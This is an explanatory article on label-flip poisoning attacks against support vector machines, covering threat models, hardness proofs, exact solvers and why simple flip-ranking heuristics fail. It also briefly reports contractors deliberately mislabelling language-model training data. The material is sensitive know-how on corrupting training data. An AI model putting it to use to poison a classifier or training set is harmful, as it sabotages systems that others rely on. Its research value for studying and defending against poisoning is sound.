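# Choosing which training labels to flip: adversarial label-flip attacks on support vector machines

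## What is a label-flip attack on a support vector machine?

A label-flip attack damages a machine-learning classifier by changing labels in its training data. A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". The attacker changes some of the labels but not the examples themselves, and the victim then trains on the altered set. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Security researchers became interested in attacking SVMs because spam, intrusion and malware detection had come to rely on machine learning, and the training data for such systems often comes from unvetted people.

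Most wrong labels do an SVM little harm. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, trained one on 100 artificial data points and measured its test error, the share of unseen, correctly labelled points that it gets wrong. The error was 1.8% with clean labels, 1.9% after they flipped 20 labels at random, and 21.8% when an algorithm chose which 20 to flip.

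Few papers study how to choose which labels to flip. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), which they called a preliminary investigation, showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a correction to the SVM's calculations as a defence. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert followed with an optimisation method, ALFA. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, a team with members from both groups, then improved the two earlier attacks and added two more in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015). Zhao, An and colleagues' *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (2017) extended the idea to other classifiers and to victims whose model the attacker cannot inspect.

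### How an SVM draws its boundary

Each training example xᵢ is a list of numbers, its features, and has a label yᵢ of either +1 or −1. A linear SVM gives any input x a score f(x) = wᵀx + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. It predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign, so the decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. Training consists of finding the w and b that minimise

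½ wᵀw + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The product yᵢ f(xᵢ) is the signed margin m of a training point. It is positive when the point lies on the side of the boundary that matches its label, and it grows as the point gets farther from the boundary on that side. The penalty for the point is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). The loss is 0 at both m = 1 and m = 3. At m = 0.4 the SVM classifies the point correctly, but the loss is 0.6 because the point is too close to the boundary. At m = −1 the loss is 2.

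Minimising the first term, ½ wᵀw, widens the gap between the lines f(x) = +1 and f(x) = −1, which lie 2/‖w‖ apart. An SVM that allows some violations in return for a wider gap is called a "soft-margin" SVM, and the regularisation constant C sets how heavily violations count against a wider gap. A few badly placed points have little effect when C is small, but the SVM changes to fit them when C is large. C has no standard value, and when Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tuned it on five real datasets by testing each candidate on held-out data, the best settings ranged from 0.0078 to 64.

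The trained classifier has a second form, which most of the attacks use:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here every training point adds a term to the score of a new input x. The label gives the term its sign. The kernel K measures how similar x is to the training point. The dual coefficient αᵢ, which always lies between 0 and C, is the weight that the point receives in training. To find these weights, the learner minimises

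½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

under the condition that Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0. If K is the plain inner product xᵀz, the result is the straight boundary of the first formula. Other kernels give curved boundaries without any need to write out the extra features that a curve would require. The most common of them in these experiments is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which equals 1 for two identical points and fades towards 0 as they move apart.

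Training points fall into three kinds according to their dual coefficients α. Reserve vectors have α = 0 and a signed margin m of at least 1. They add nothing to the score, and deleting them all would not move the boundary. Margin vectors have α strictly between 0 and C, and sit exactly at m = 1. Error vectors have α = C and m of 1 or less. Despite the name, an error vector with m = 0.5 is on the correct side of the boundary, but inside the gap.

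### What one flip does

Flipping a label changes yᵢ to −yᵢ, so the point's signed margin with respect to the current boundary changes from m to −m, and its hinge loss changes from max(0, 1 − m) to max(0, 1 + m). If m is at least 1, the loss rises from 0 to 1 + m.

| Kind of training point | Dual coefficient α | Signed margin m | Loss before the flip | Loss after the flip, boundary unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
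| Reserve vector | 0 | 1 or more | 0 | 1 + m |
| Margin vector | between 0 and C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Error vector | C | 1 or less | 1 − m | max(0, 1 + m) |

Flipping the label of an error vector that was already on the wrong side of the decision boundary (m below 0) reduces its loss, so the data fit the SVM better.

These losses only describe the old boundary, and the victim will retrain. For example, suppose four training points lie on a line at −2, −1, 1 and 2, the first two labelled −1 and the others +1, and C = 1. Training gives f(x) = x, which puts the boundary at 0. The points at −1 and 1 are margin vectors, and the outer two are reserve vectors with m = 2. Flipping the label of the point at 2 gives it a loss of 3 on the old boundary and raises the training objective from 0.5 to 3.5. The constant score f(x) = −1 lowers the objective to 2, its minimum, because only the correctly labelled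 point at 1 still has a loss. The retrained SVM therefore puts every input in the negative class.

Flipping the label at 1 instead does less damage. Retraining moves the boundary to between 1 and 2, and large positive inputs are still classified correctly. Each attack changed one label in four, a very large share, but the mechanism is the same with hundreds of points. The flip creates a loss, the learner moves the boundary to reduce it, and correctly labelled points end up on the wrong side.

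The second formula shows the same effect. The point at 2 was a reserve vector, so it contributed nothing to the clean score. After the flip it has a positive α and a reversed sign, so it moves the scores of similar inputs towards the wrong class. This effect is local under an RBF kernel, because similarity fades with distance, but a linear kernel spreads it across the whole boundary. Under either kernel, α cannot exceed C, which limits the effect of one flipped point. An attacker corrupting a large training set therefore needs many flips whose effects add up, and random flips across both classes tend to cancel each other.

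### What the attacker may do

The main papers on SVMs share a threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker. The attacker cannot change the features or add or remove examples. He may change at most L labels, where L is the flip budget, and every flip uses the same amount of it. He knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm. He aims to maximize the test error of the retrained SVM. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe this as a denial of service, in which the attacker wants to make the classifier useless rather than cause a particular mistake.

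Xiao, Xiao and Eckert acknowledge that equal cost is a simplification. Their 2012 formulation gives each label its own cost and limits the total with a budget, but their experiments set every cost to 1. (They write γ for the regularisation constant and C for the budget, which can confuse readers comparing the papers.) In a real system, some labels would surely be harder to change unnoticed than others. A reviewer is more likely to notice an obvious advertisement for pills marked "legitimate" than a mislabelled borderline newsletter.

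Full knowledge is a stronger assumption, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues made to find the largest loss of performance an SVM could suffer and so judge whether the threat deserved attention. Their figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, although they cannot be an exact worst case, because finding the most damaging set of flips takes too much computation for all but tiny problems. The budgets are also generous, reaching 60 labels out of 200, or 30%, in the 2012 experiments on real data, although the authors remark that an adversary usually controls only a small part of the training data.

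Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, class label flipping as a special case of data poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data and may also insert examples he has made. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and changes the input to a trained model, as when a spammer pads a message with unrelated words so that a filter lets it through.

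Careless or tired annotators produce random label noise, which a large body of older work studies. Unlike in an attack, nobody selects these errors for their effect. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert concluded from results like the 1.9% and 21.8% above that the assumptions behind learning methods built for random noise may be too optimistic when an adversary chooses the errors.

Zhao, An and colleagues distinguish an availability attack, which lowers the victim's overall accuracy, from an integrity attack, which makes the victim give the attacker's preferred answers on inputs the attacker has chosen. A spammer who wants his own messages delivered would choose an integrity attack, because he has no reason to ruin the filter for everyone and would rather not draw attention. An integrity attack can succeed completely while the overall test error hardly changes, so experiments that measure only test error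 would miss it.

### Who could change the labels

The papers describe several ways an attacker could influence training labels. In collaborative spam filtering, the filter learns from users who mark messages as spam or not, so an attacker needs only an account that the filter protects. PDFRate, an online service that detects malicious PDF files, asked users to validate its decisions on the files they submitted, and could use the replies to update its classifier. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues mention "crowdturfing" sites, which pay people to carry out spam campaigns on social networks. Researchers train detectors on data from those sites, so the sites' administrators can pollute it. Zhao, An and colleagues add film ratings on Netflix and paid workers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

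None of these routes gives quite the power that the threat model assumes. A spam filter user can relabel only the mail in his own inbox, and a crowd worker can mislabel only the items he is shown. Neither can survey the whole training set and pick the L labels whose flipping would do the most damage. An insider with access to the stored dataset, or someone who had broken into it, could do this.

Paid workers do sometimes give wrong labels on purpose. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a contractor who had trained models for several companies admitted that they would choose between outputs at random or "purposely choose the [worst] output". The article summarises a September 2026 report for the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). When a rater's job is to pick the better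 of two answers, picking the worse one is a flipped label.

The case is weak evidence about attacks. It rests on one anonymous account, the labels were for language models rather than an SVM, and the worker seems to have acted out of indifference or resentment, with no plan for which labels to corrupt. The worker doubted that the wrong labels made much difference, and may well have been right, since some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. The case does show that a person with ordinary access can enter wrong labels on purpose and keep doing it for some time.

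### Why 50% error is the reference point

Experiments in this field often report how many flips it takes to push the test error to 50%. This benchmark makes sense when the test set has equal numbers of points from the two classes, as it did in Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's experiments. Random guessing gets about half of such a set wrong, and so does a classifier that always gives the same answer, like the one in the four-point example. If an SVM has 50% error on such a set, its predictions carry no information about the class.

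Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treat 50% error as the worst that can happen to the SVM and count anything beyond it as regained predictive power. Anyone who notices that an SVM has 70% error on a balanced set can reverse its predictions and get 30% error. But an operator who never checks the classifier against trustworthy labels will suffer more mistakes at 70% than at 50%.

The reference point also depends on the mix of classes. If nine out of ten test emails are legitimate, a filter that passes everything has an error of 10%, so one with 50% error is much worse than no filter. The clean SVM's error is also not always near zero. In one of the 2012 examples, a linear SVM trained on clean labels had a test error of 23.5% on data that only a curve could separate, so an attack that raised the error to 50% would have added 26.5 percentage points.

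An attack on this scale is also easy to notice. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that victims may detect label flipping from abnormal test errors, but only after they have used the computing power for training, so the attack still works as a denial of service. This argument applies to large neural networks but barely applies to an SVM with a few hundred training points, which an ordinary computer can retrain in moments. The harm to such an SVM depends on whether the victim has no clean labels to test against or does not test the model.

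## Why is the most damaging set of flips hard to find?

To learn how much damage a set of flips does, an attacker has to retrain the SVM on the altered labels and test the result. Searching for the best set therefore means solving one optimisation problem with another inside it, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem. Write y for the clean labels, z for the labels after the attack, and T for a set of correctly labelled test points. The attacker's task is to

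choose z to maximise the number of points in T that f_z misclassifies, where

f_z minimises ½ wᵀw + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ f(xᵢ)), and

zᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most L training points.

The middle line is ordinary SVM training on the altered labels. Xiao and colleagues formulated the problem almost this way in 2012, but used the total loss on T instead of the number of errors. In practice, T has to be a sample of clean data the attacker already has, because the attacker cannot see the inputs the victim's model will classify later.

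One explanation is that the two levels of the problem conflict. The learner looks for a classifier that generalises well, while the attacker wants that same classifier to generalise badly, so they are not trying to reduce the same quantity. The labels add to the difficulty because each is either +1 or −1, so the attacker cannot change one slightly, see whether the error rises and continue in that direction. ALFA and the gradient attacks both replace the problem with an easier one.

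### Why flips interact

A flip that does a lot of damage alone may add nothing to another flip, or even undo it. Take the four-point example again, with training points at −2, −1, 1 and 2 and the clean boundary at 0. Suppose that unseen inputs are positive or negative equally often and that the sign gives the true class. Solving the training problem for several sets of flips gives these results:

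| Labels flipped | Score after retraining | Unseen inputs that the SVM gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| at 2 | f(x) = −1 | all positive inputs (50% error) |
| at 1 | boundary between 1 and 2 | positive inputs below the boundary |
| at 1 and 2 | negative everywhere | all positive inputs (50% error) |
| at −1 and 1 | f(x) = x/2 | none |
| at −2 and 2 | f(x) = −x/2 | all inputs (100% error) |

Once the label at 2 is wrong, flipping the one at 1 as well wastes part of the budget. The flips at −1 and 1 cancel because each moves the boundary away from 0 in the opposite direction. An SVM trained with both flips still classifies every input correctly, even though half its training labels are wrong. An attacker who measured each flip separately and added up the damage would wrongly expect this pair to work.

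Xiao and colleagues concluded that choosing flips by looking only at the current classifier is ineffective, because any one flip may change the classifier. In principle, the attacker has to evaluate every combination of flips.

### How many sets there are

With 300 training points there are 300 single flips and 44,850 pairs, and a computer can try them all. But there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 flips, and even a machine that retrained a million SVMs every second would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ years to try them. Xiao and colleagues started an exhaustive search for the true optimum of a problem this size on a 12-core workstation, but stopped it after a month because it was progressing so slowly.

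A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. There are as many ways to pick 20 numbers from a list of 300 as to pick 20 of 300 labels to flip, but sorting the list finds the 20 numbers with the largest sum. The attack papers give a brief answer to whether a similar shortcut exists for label flips.

### What the hardness claims prove

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in a large family called NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

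Xiao and colleagues avoided an exact solution for two reasons. Even fully linear bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, and the group's reformulation of the attack contains an integer programme, which is also NP-hard in general. In their 2015 paper, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues called the choice of flips an NP-hard subset-selection problem.

These arguments don't prove that label flipping is hard, because easy problems can also be written as subset selections or integer programmes. Picking the 20 largest of 300 numbers is one example. To prove that label flipping is hard, one has to show that it could be used to solve some problem already known to be hard, a step called a reduction.

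Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) give a reduction for a related problem in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. Their attacker cares about one prediction, like a loan applicant who wants the model to approve his own application. They define the robustness r of a training set as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every label and gives the target point the class the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether r is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that the problem is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

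The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether some set of fewer than κ nodes in a network touches every link. Gupta and colleagues turn each node into a training point labelled −1, with a 1 in a feature of its own and 0 elsewhere. Each link becomes a training point labelled +1, with a 1 in the features of its two end nodes and in one extra feature. The target has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −1.

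If the classifier has no constant b, the target's class forces the weight of the extra feature to be negative. A link point can then score above zero only if at least one of its end nodes has a positive weight, which contradicts that node's label unless the attacker has flipped it. So every link must have at least one flipped end node. Flipping a link's own label doesn't reduce the number of flips needed, because the attacker could flip one of its end nodes instead.

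The proof as printed has a gap, however, because the classifiers in the paper have a constant b. If every weight is 1 and b is −2, node points score −1, link points score 1 and the target scores −1, so this classifier meets every requirement with no flips, whatever the network looks like. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be repaired by adding κ training points with all features equal to 0 and the label +1. A classifier that fits these points cannot have a negative b, and flipping them all would use up the budget, so the original argument then works.

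Even when repaired, the theorem covers a different task from the attack on an SVM. Robustness in this sense depends on whether a suitable classifier exists, while the attack depends on which classifier SVM training returns, so the two can give different numbers of flips. Suppose the target in the four-point example is the input 3 and the attacker wants it classified as negative. Any linear rule that does this gets at least two of the four clean labels wrong, so r = 2. But flipping only the label at 2 is enough against the SVM, because a soft-margin SVM does not have to fit all its training labels. The theorem also does not cover the error over a whole test set.

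### One prediction is easy when C is very small

For some SVMs, the targeted version of the problem has the kind of shortcut that sorting provides. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, studied SVMs without the constant b and with a very small C. They proved that if

C Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1 for every training point i,

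then every dual coefficient α equals C, whatever the labels are.

The proof uses the slope of the dual objective with respect to αᵢ, which is Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1. Since no α can exceed C, the sum is at most C Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)|, which the condition limits to 1. The slope is therefore never positive, so raising αᵢ never makes the objective worse, and training can raise every α to C.

Retraining then changes only the signs of the flipped labels. The score of a test point x is C Σᵢ zᵢ K(xᵢ, x), so each training label contributes a separate term. Suppose the clean SVM puts x in the positive class, and let aᵢ = yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) be the contribution of label i, leaving out the common factor C. If S is the sum of all the contributions, flipping label i reduces S by 2aᵢ. To change the prediction, the attacker must flip labels whose contributions add up to more than S/2.

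Flipping the largest contributions first changes the prediction with the fewest flips. With contributions of 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1, S is 12. Flipping the label that contributes 5 leaves 2, so the prediction stays the same. Flipping the 4 as well leaves −6, and the prediction changes. No single flip is enough, since none reduces the sum by more than 10. The method works for any number of flips, because no set of k contributions has a larger total than the k largest. Sorting the contributions is fast even with tens of thousands of labels.

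The condition requires a small C. Under an RBF kernel, every point has a similarity of 1 to itself and more than 0 to every other point, so the condition always fails at C = 1, the value Xiao and colleagues used in their 2012 experiments. With n training points, a C of 1/n or less always meets the condition. For 300 points, 1/n is about 0.003, which is lower than any value that Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose by tuning.

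The constant b also makes the search harder. An SVM with b must satisfy Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ = 0. If all the α are equal, this holds only when the two classes have the same number of labels. Flipping one label in a balanced training set makes the classes unequal in size, so the other weights have to change.

A small C can also make a classifier less accurate, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, when they used features from a pretrained network. In that setting, they could guarantee that some predictions would stay the same after any change of 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training set.

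### Counting errors is harder than changing one prediction

An attacker who wants a high test error has to choose one set of flips for all the test points, but ranking the training points by their contribution gives a different order for each test point. The training emails that support the filter's classification of an advertisement for pills are probably not the ones that support its classification of a fake invoice.

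The most damaging set of flips is hard to find because test error depends on how many signed margins over T fall below zero. Moving a margin from 0.1 to −0.1 adds an error, but moving another from −0.1 to −5 adds none. If the attacker only wanted to lower the sum of the margins, each label would contribute a separate term to that sum when C is very small, and sorting would find the best flips.

A change to Gupta and colleagues' construction shows that counting is enough to make the problem NP-hard. The changed construction starts with any network of nodes and links and gives each node a training point labelled +1, with a 1 in its own feature and 0 elsewhere. It then adds one more point of the same kind, with its own feature, labelled −1. Because no two points share a feature, a linear SVM without the bias term b sets each weight separately. Each weight has the sign of its point's label and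 a size of 1, or C if C is smaller than 1.

The test set has one point for each link, with true class +1. Each point has a 1 in the features of the link's two end nodes and ½ in the extra feature. If the weights have size 1, its score on clean labels is 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5. Flipping the label of either end node changes the score to −½, and flipping both changes it to −2.5. Flipping the extra point only raises the score. Flipping a node's label therefore misclassifies exactly the test points for the links attached to that node, so L flips can misclassify the whole test set only if some L nodes together touch every link. A fast method for finding the most damaging flips would therefore also solve vertex cover.

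This reduction works for test error, at least for linear SVMs without the bias term b, and it holds for any value of C. It only shows that the problem is hard in the worst case, though. The reduction uses artificial data, and a spam dataset may well have a structure that makes damaging flips easy to find.

The same construction shows that an attacker who repeatedly makes the most damaging flip and retrains can still miss the best set. Suppose a hub is linked to three inner nodes, each of which is also linked to its own outer node. There are six links, and so six test points. Flipping the hub causes three errors, flipping an inner node causes two, and flipping an outer node causes one. With three flips allowed, the attacker flips the hub first, and each later flip adds only one error, for a total of five. Flipping the three inner nodes would have caused all six. Retraining does not change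 the weight of any other label here, so the attacker falls short only because the errors caused by different flips overlap.

### Solving small problems exactly

An NP-hard problem can still be solvable when it is small. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves the bilevel problem without approximation. The paper mainly concerns graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A very wide neural network trained with the soft-margin loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel, so the method works on SVMs without the bias term b and accepts any kernel. The solver either produces a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed set of flips changes a prediction, or finds flips that do change it.

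The main step is to replace SVM training with the conditions that a trained SVM has to meet. Let mᵢ = zᵢ f(xᵢ) be the signed margin of training point i under the tainted labels. The conditions are

mᵢ − 1 = uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ and vᵢ at least 0,

uᵢ αᵢ = 0, and

vᵢ (C − αᵢ) = 0,

and each αᵢ has to lie between 0 and C. The number uᵢ is the distance by which the margin exceeds 1, and vᵢ is the hinge loss. A positive uᵢ makes the point a reserve vector, and a positive vᵢ makes it an error vector.

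SVM training is a convex problem, so every local optimum is also global, and any α values that satisfy the optimality conditions at every training point are a solution. A list of equations can therefore replace the line "f_z minimises ..." in the bilevel problem, and the solver can search for the labels and the trained SVM at the same time.

The equations contain products such as zᵢ αᵢ, which standard solvers cannot handle directly. Since zᵢ takes only two values and αᵢ lies between 0 and C, a few linear inequalities can express the product exactly. A new variable s stands for zα, with the constraints

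−α ≤ s ≤ α and α − C(1 − z) ≤ s ≤ C(1 + z) − α.

If z = 1, these leave only s = α, and if z = −1, only s = −α. The conditions requiring one of two numbers to be zero add two more yes-or-no variables for each training point. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Sabanayagam and colleagues gave it to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

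The programme has three yes-or-no variables for each training label, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. One version tests a single prediction. A second, "collective" version finds the single set of flips that changes the most predictions over a whole test set, which requires another yes-or-no variable for each test point. The collective version is close to the attacker's problem, but it counts changed predictions rather than errors, and some changes may correct a mistake.

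The problems solved this way were small. On a two-class citation network with 20 labelled training nodes and 50 test nodes (110 yes-or-no variables), the collective version took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. The version for a single prediction took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Trying every set of flips seems feasible in the two-class experiments of Sabanayagam and colleagues, although they describe it as infeasible beyond one or two flips. Twenty labels have only about a million possible settings, so a program that trained each 20-point SVM in a millisecond would finish in under 20 minutes. The exact method has a clearer advantage on their six-class citation dataset, which had 120 training labels. There are about 3.7 billion ways to choose 6 of 120 labels, even before choosing the new class for each, and the solver took 1 to 30 minutes per prediction.

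Running time depends on more than the number of labels. A seven-class dataset with only 70 labels took too long to solve exactly, and Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to the larger C they used, about 0.004 compared with 0.0001 on the six-class data. This fits the small-C result, because retraining matters less the closer an SVM comes to having every α equal to C.

The exact results are also the best evidence of how flips combine on real data. The table shows the largest share of the 50 test predictions that a single set of flips could change. These figures are for a standard graph network on the two-class citation data, averaged over five runs.

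| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Largest share of predictions changed | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | |
| 2 | 44.4% | 30.8 points |
| 3 | 53.2% | 8.8 points |
| 4 | 56.4% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 56.4% | 0 points |
| 6 | 58.4% | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 91.6% | 33.2 points |

On average, the second flip adds more than twice as much damage as the first, the fifth adds none, and the damage jumps again by the tenth. Sabanayagam and colleagues saw similar plateaus for other networks and datasets and could not explain them. The results vary considerably (the standard deviation at two flips is 10.7 points), but the averages give little support to the idea that each flip does a roughly fixed amount of damage.

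With four flips out of 20, the solver could not certify any graph network's predictions on this dataset when it tested each prediction separately, so for every test node, some set of four flips might change its class. When it tested all the predictions together, it found that no single set of four could change more than about 60% of them, because different test nodes are vulnerable to different flips.

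Gupta and colleagues also used a mixed-integer programme for their robustness problem, and found that it too worked only for small datasets. For larger ones, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The total can never exceed the true r, because a classifier that fits all the altered labels also fits those in each part. A separate procedure finds an actual set of changes, which gives an upper bound on r. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, they found that changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough to make a classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.

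The 2012 problem, which was too large for exhaustive search, is also much larger than the collective problems above. With 300 training labels and the 800 test points used in the 2012 experiments, the programme would have 1,700 yes-or-no variables instead of 110. Without an exact solution at that size, the test error that an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the highest error that the same number of flips could cause.

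## What do simple ranking rules flip, and why do they fall short?

Choosing flips takes the least compute when the attacker trains one SVM on the clean labels, sorts the training points by their scores, and flips the first L labels. In 2012, Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with two rules of this kind. Nearest-first flips the labels of the points closest to the clean decision boundary, and furthest-first flips those furthest from it. They described nearest-first as the work of a thoughtless labeller who gets the hard cases wrong, and furthest-first as the work of a malicious one who deliberately mislabels the easy cases.

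Both rules measure distance to the decision boundary in the kernel's feature space, where it equals |f(x)|/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every point, sorting by |f(x)| gives the same order.

### Random flips as the baseline

The usual baseline flips L labels picked uniformly at random, which requires no SVM. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) classes this as an attack that needs only the training data, while chosen flips also require access to the model and the training procedure.

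Random flips have a systematic effect that a little algebra makes visible. If each label flips with probability μ, the average hinge loss of a point with signed margin m is

(1 − μ) max(0, 1 − m) + μ max(0, 1 + m),

which is the same as

(1 − 2μ) max(0, 1 − m) + 2μ + μ max(0, |m| − 1).

The first term is the ordinary hinge loss scaled down, which acts like a smaller C. The second is a constant and does not affect training. Only the third is new, and it penalises every point outside the gap, on either side, in proportion to how far out it lies. With 10% of labels flipped, this term adds 0.5 to the average loss of a point at m = 6 and nothing to that of a point inside the gap.

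Because of this penalty term, random label noise can change which classifier an SVM learns. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that Manwani and Sastry proved that minimising the hinge loss is not robust to uniform label noise, meaning that the noise can change the misclassification probability. But the penalty depends on the size of a score, not on its sign. If the two classes are mirror images across the boundary, the penalty shrinks all the scores and leaves the boundary where it was. It moves the boundary when the data are lopsided, such as when one class stretches much farther out than the other.

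One draw of 20 random flips can do more or less damage than the average draw. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues kept the most damaging of ten random draws in their 2015 experiments, so their random baseline does somewhat more damage than ordinary labelling mistakes would.

### Nearest-first flips labels that hardly matter

Flipping a label close to the clean boundary adds little loss. A point at m = 0.2 already has a loss of 0.8, and the flip raises it to 1.2. A soft-margin SVM routinely tolerates losses of this size near its boundary, and Xiao and colleagues gave this as the reason nearest-first was the weakest of their rules.

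Flipping the labels nearest the boundary is even less effective when the classes overlap. Roughly half of the points there may already be on the wrong side, and flipping the label of one of those (m below 0) lowers its loss, which largely cancels the increases from flipping the others. Because a point on the boundary is nearly equally likely to have either label, flipping every label in a narrow band around it uses up the attacker's budget but leaves the training data statistically much the same.

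If the classes don't overlap, the nearest points are margin vectors, and flipping one raises its loss from 0 to 2. This can move the boundary, but usually not far, because it only has to move past the flipped points to fit their new labels, as with the label at 1 in the four-point example. Nearest-first also doesn't account for class, so flips on the two sides often work against each other, like the pair at −1 and 1 that left every prediction correct.

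On all ten real datasets in the 2012 paper, nearest-first needed more flips than random flipping to reach 50% error, although random flipping did less damage in three of the four small artificial examples. Nearest-first can plausibly do worse than chance because a random draw usually includes some distant points, which nearest-first leaves until last.

### Furthest-first creates the largest losses

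Flipping a point with signed margin m = 4 raises its loss on the clean boundary by 5, compared with 0.4 for the point at m = 0.2. Flipping the L points with the largest signed margins gives the highest total loss on the clean boundary of any L flips, and ALFA starts from this choice.

Furthest-first is a slightly different rule, because distance has no sign. A training point deep on the wrong side, at m = −3, is also far from the boundary. Flipping its label reduces its loss from 4 to 0 and removes its pull on the boundary, so the attacker has used part of the budget to help preserve the existing boundary. This can happen where a linear SVM fits badly, such as on data that only a curve can separate, but not on cleanly separated data. Sorting by m instead of by distance avoids the mistake.

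A bigger problem is that a large loss does not guarantee a large effect on the retrained SVM. Suppose 50 points lie at 1 with the label +1, 50 lie at −1 with the label −1, and one more positive point lies far out at D. With C = 1 and a linear kernel, the clean SVM is f(x) = x. Furthest-first flips the outlying point, which then has a loss of 1 + D under this SVM.

If D is 90, the loss is 91, and retraining returns the same classifier, f(x) = x. If D is 200, retraining returns f(x) = −1, which puts every input in the negative class. The effect of flipping this one label out of 101 therefore depends on where the point lies.

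The dual coefficients explain the difference. With one feature, w is a single number, the sum of αᵢ zᵢ xᵢ over the training points. The flipped point's α rises to its limit, C = 1, so at D = 90 it adds −90 to w. The correctly labelled points cancel this by raising their own coefficients, from a total of 1 before the flip to 91 after it. They can do so because each of the 100 points has a limit of 1. The condition Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ = 0 requires the correctly labelled positive points to have a slightly larger total than the negative ones, so the positive points reach their limit first, at D = 98. Beyond that, the classifier has to change.

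Under a linear kernel, the pull of a flipped point is therefore at most C times the length of its feature vector, however large its loss, and the correctly labelled points can offset much of this. But several flips together can be enough, and ten flipped points at 9 would also put every input in the negative class.

### Why the kernel changes the value of distance

With a linear kernel, the feature vector of a point is the point itself, so its length has no upper limit. We can measure that length from the centre of the data, because Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ = 0 means that subtracting the same vector from every training point leaves w unchanged. A point far from the boundary then usually has a long feature vector, so with α at its cap it contributes a larger term to w than a point near the boundary. This is the main reason to expect furthest-first to work on linear SVMs.

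An RBF kernel removes this advantage. Every feature vector has length 1, because its squared length is K(x, x) = exp(0) = 1. The squared distance between the feature vectors of x and z is therefore 2 − 2K(x, z). Since K is always positive, any two points are less than √2 apart in feature space, however far apart they are in the original data.

Flipping the label of the outlying point in the last example does little damage under this kernel. With γ = 0.5 and D = 200, the outlier's similarity to the other 100 points is practically zero. The clean SVM gives a score of 1 to the outlier and the points at 1, and a score of −1 to the points at −1, so all 101 points are equally far from the boundary. Flipping the outlier's label moves the boundary between the two groups by less than 0.04. The predictions do change around the outlier and in the empty regions far from all the data, where the sign of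 b decides the class, but few test points are likely to lie in those areas.

Under an RBF kernel, the points with the largest scores generally lie deep inside their own class, with several support vectors of that class close by. Flipping one of them adds a term of at most C, in the wrong direction, to the scores of similar inputs. If those inputs have clean scores of about 1.5 and C is 1, the term alone leaves them at about 0.5 or more, so they are still classified correctly. The α values of neighbouring points can also increase, which pushes the scores back up. Getting the whole neighbourhood misclassified takes several flips close together, but furthest-first does not choose points for being near each other.

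The experiments only partly agree with this account. In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that furthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs but was not very effective against RBF ones. They suggested that label flips far from the boundary may not generally affect non-linear SVMs. But in the 2012 experiments, furthest-first beat random flipping under the RBF kernel on all ten datasets. Some of the disagreement may be because the 2015 experiments tuned C and the kernel width for each dataset, while the 2012 experiments kept C at 1.

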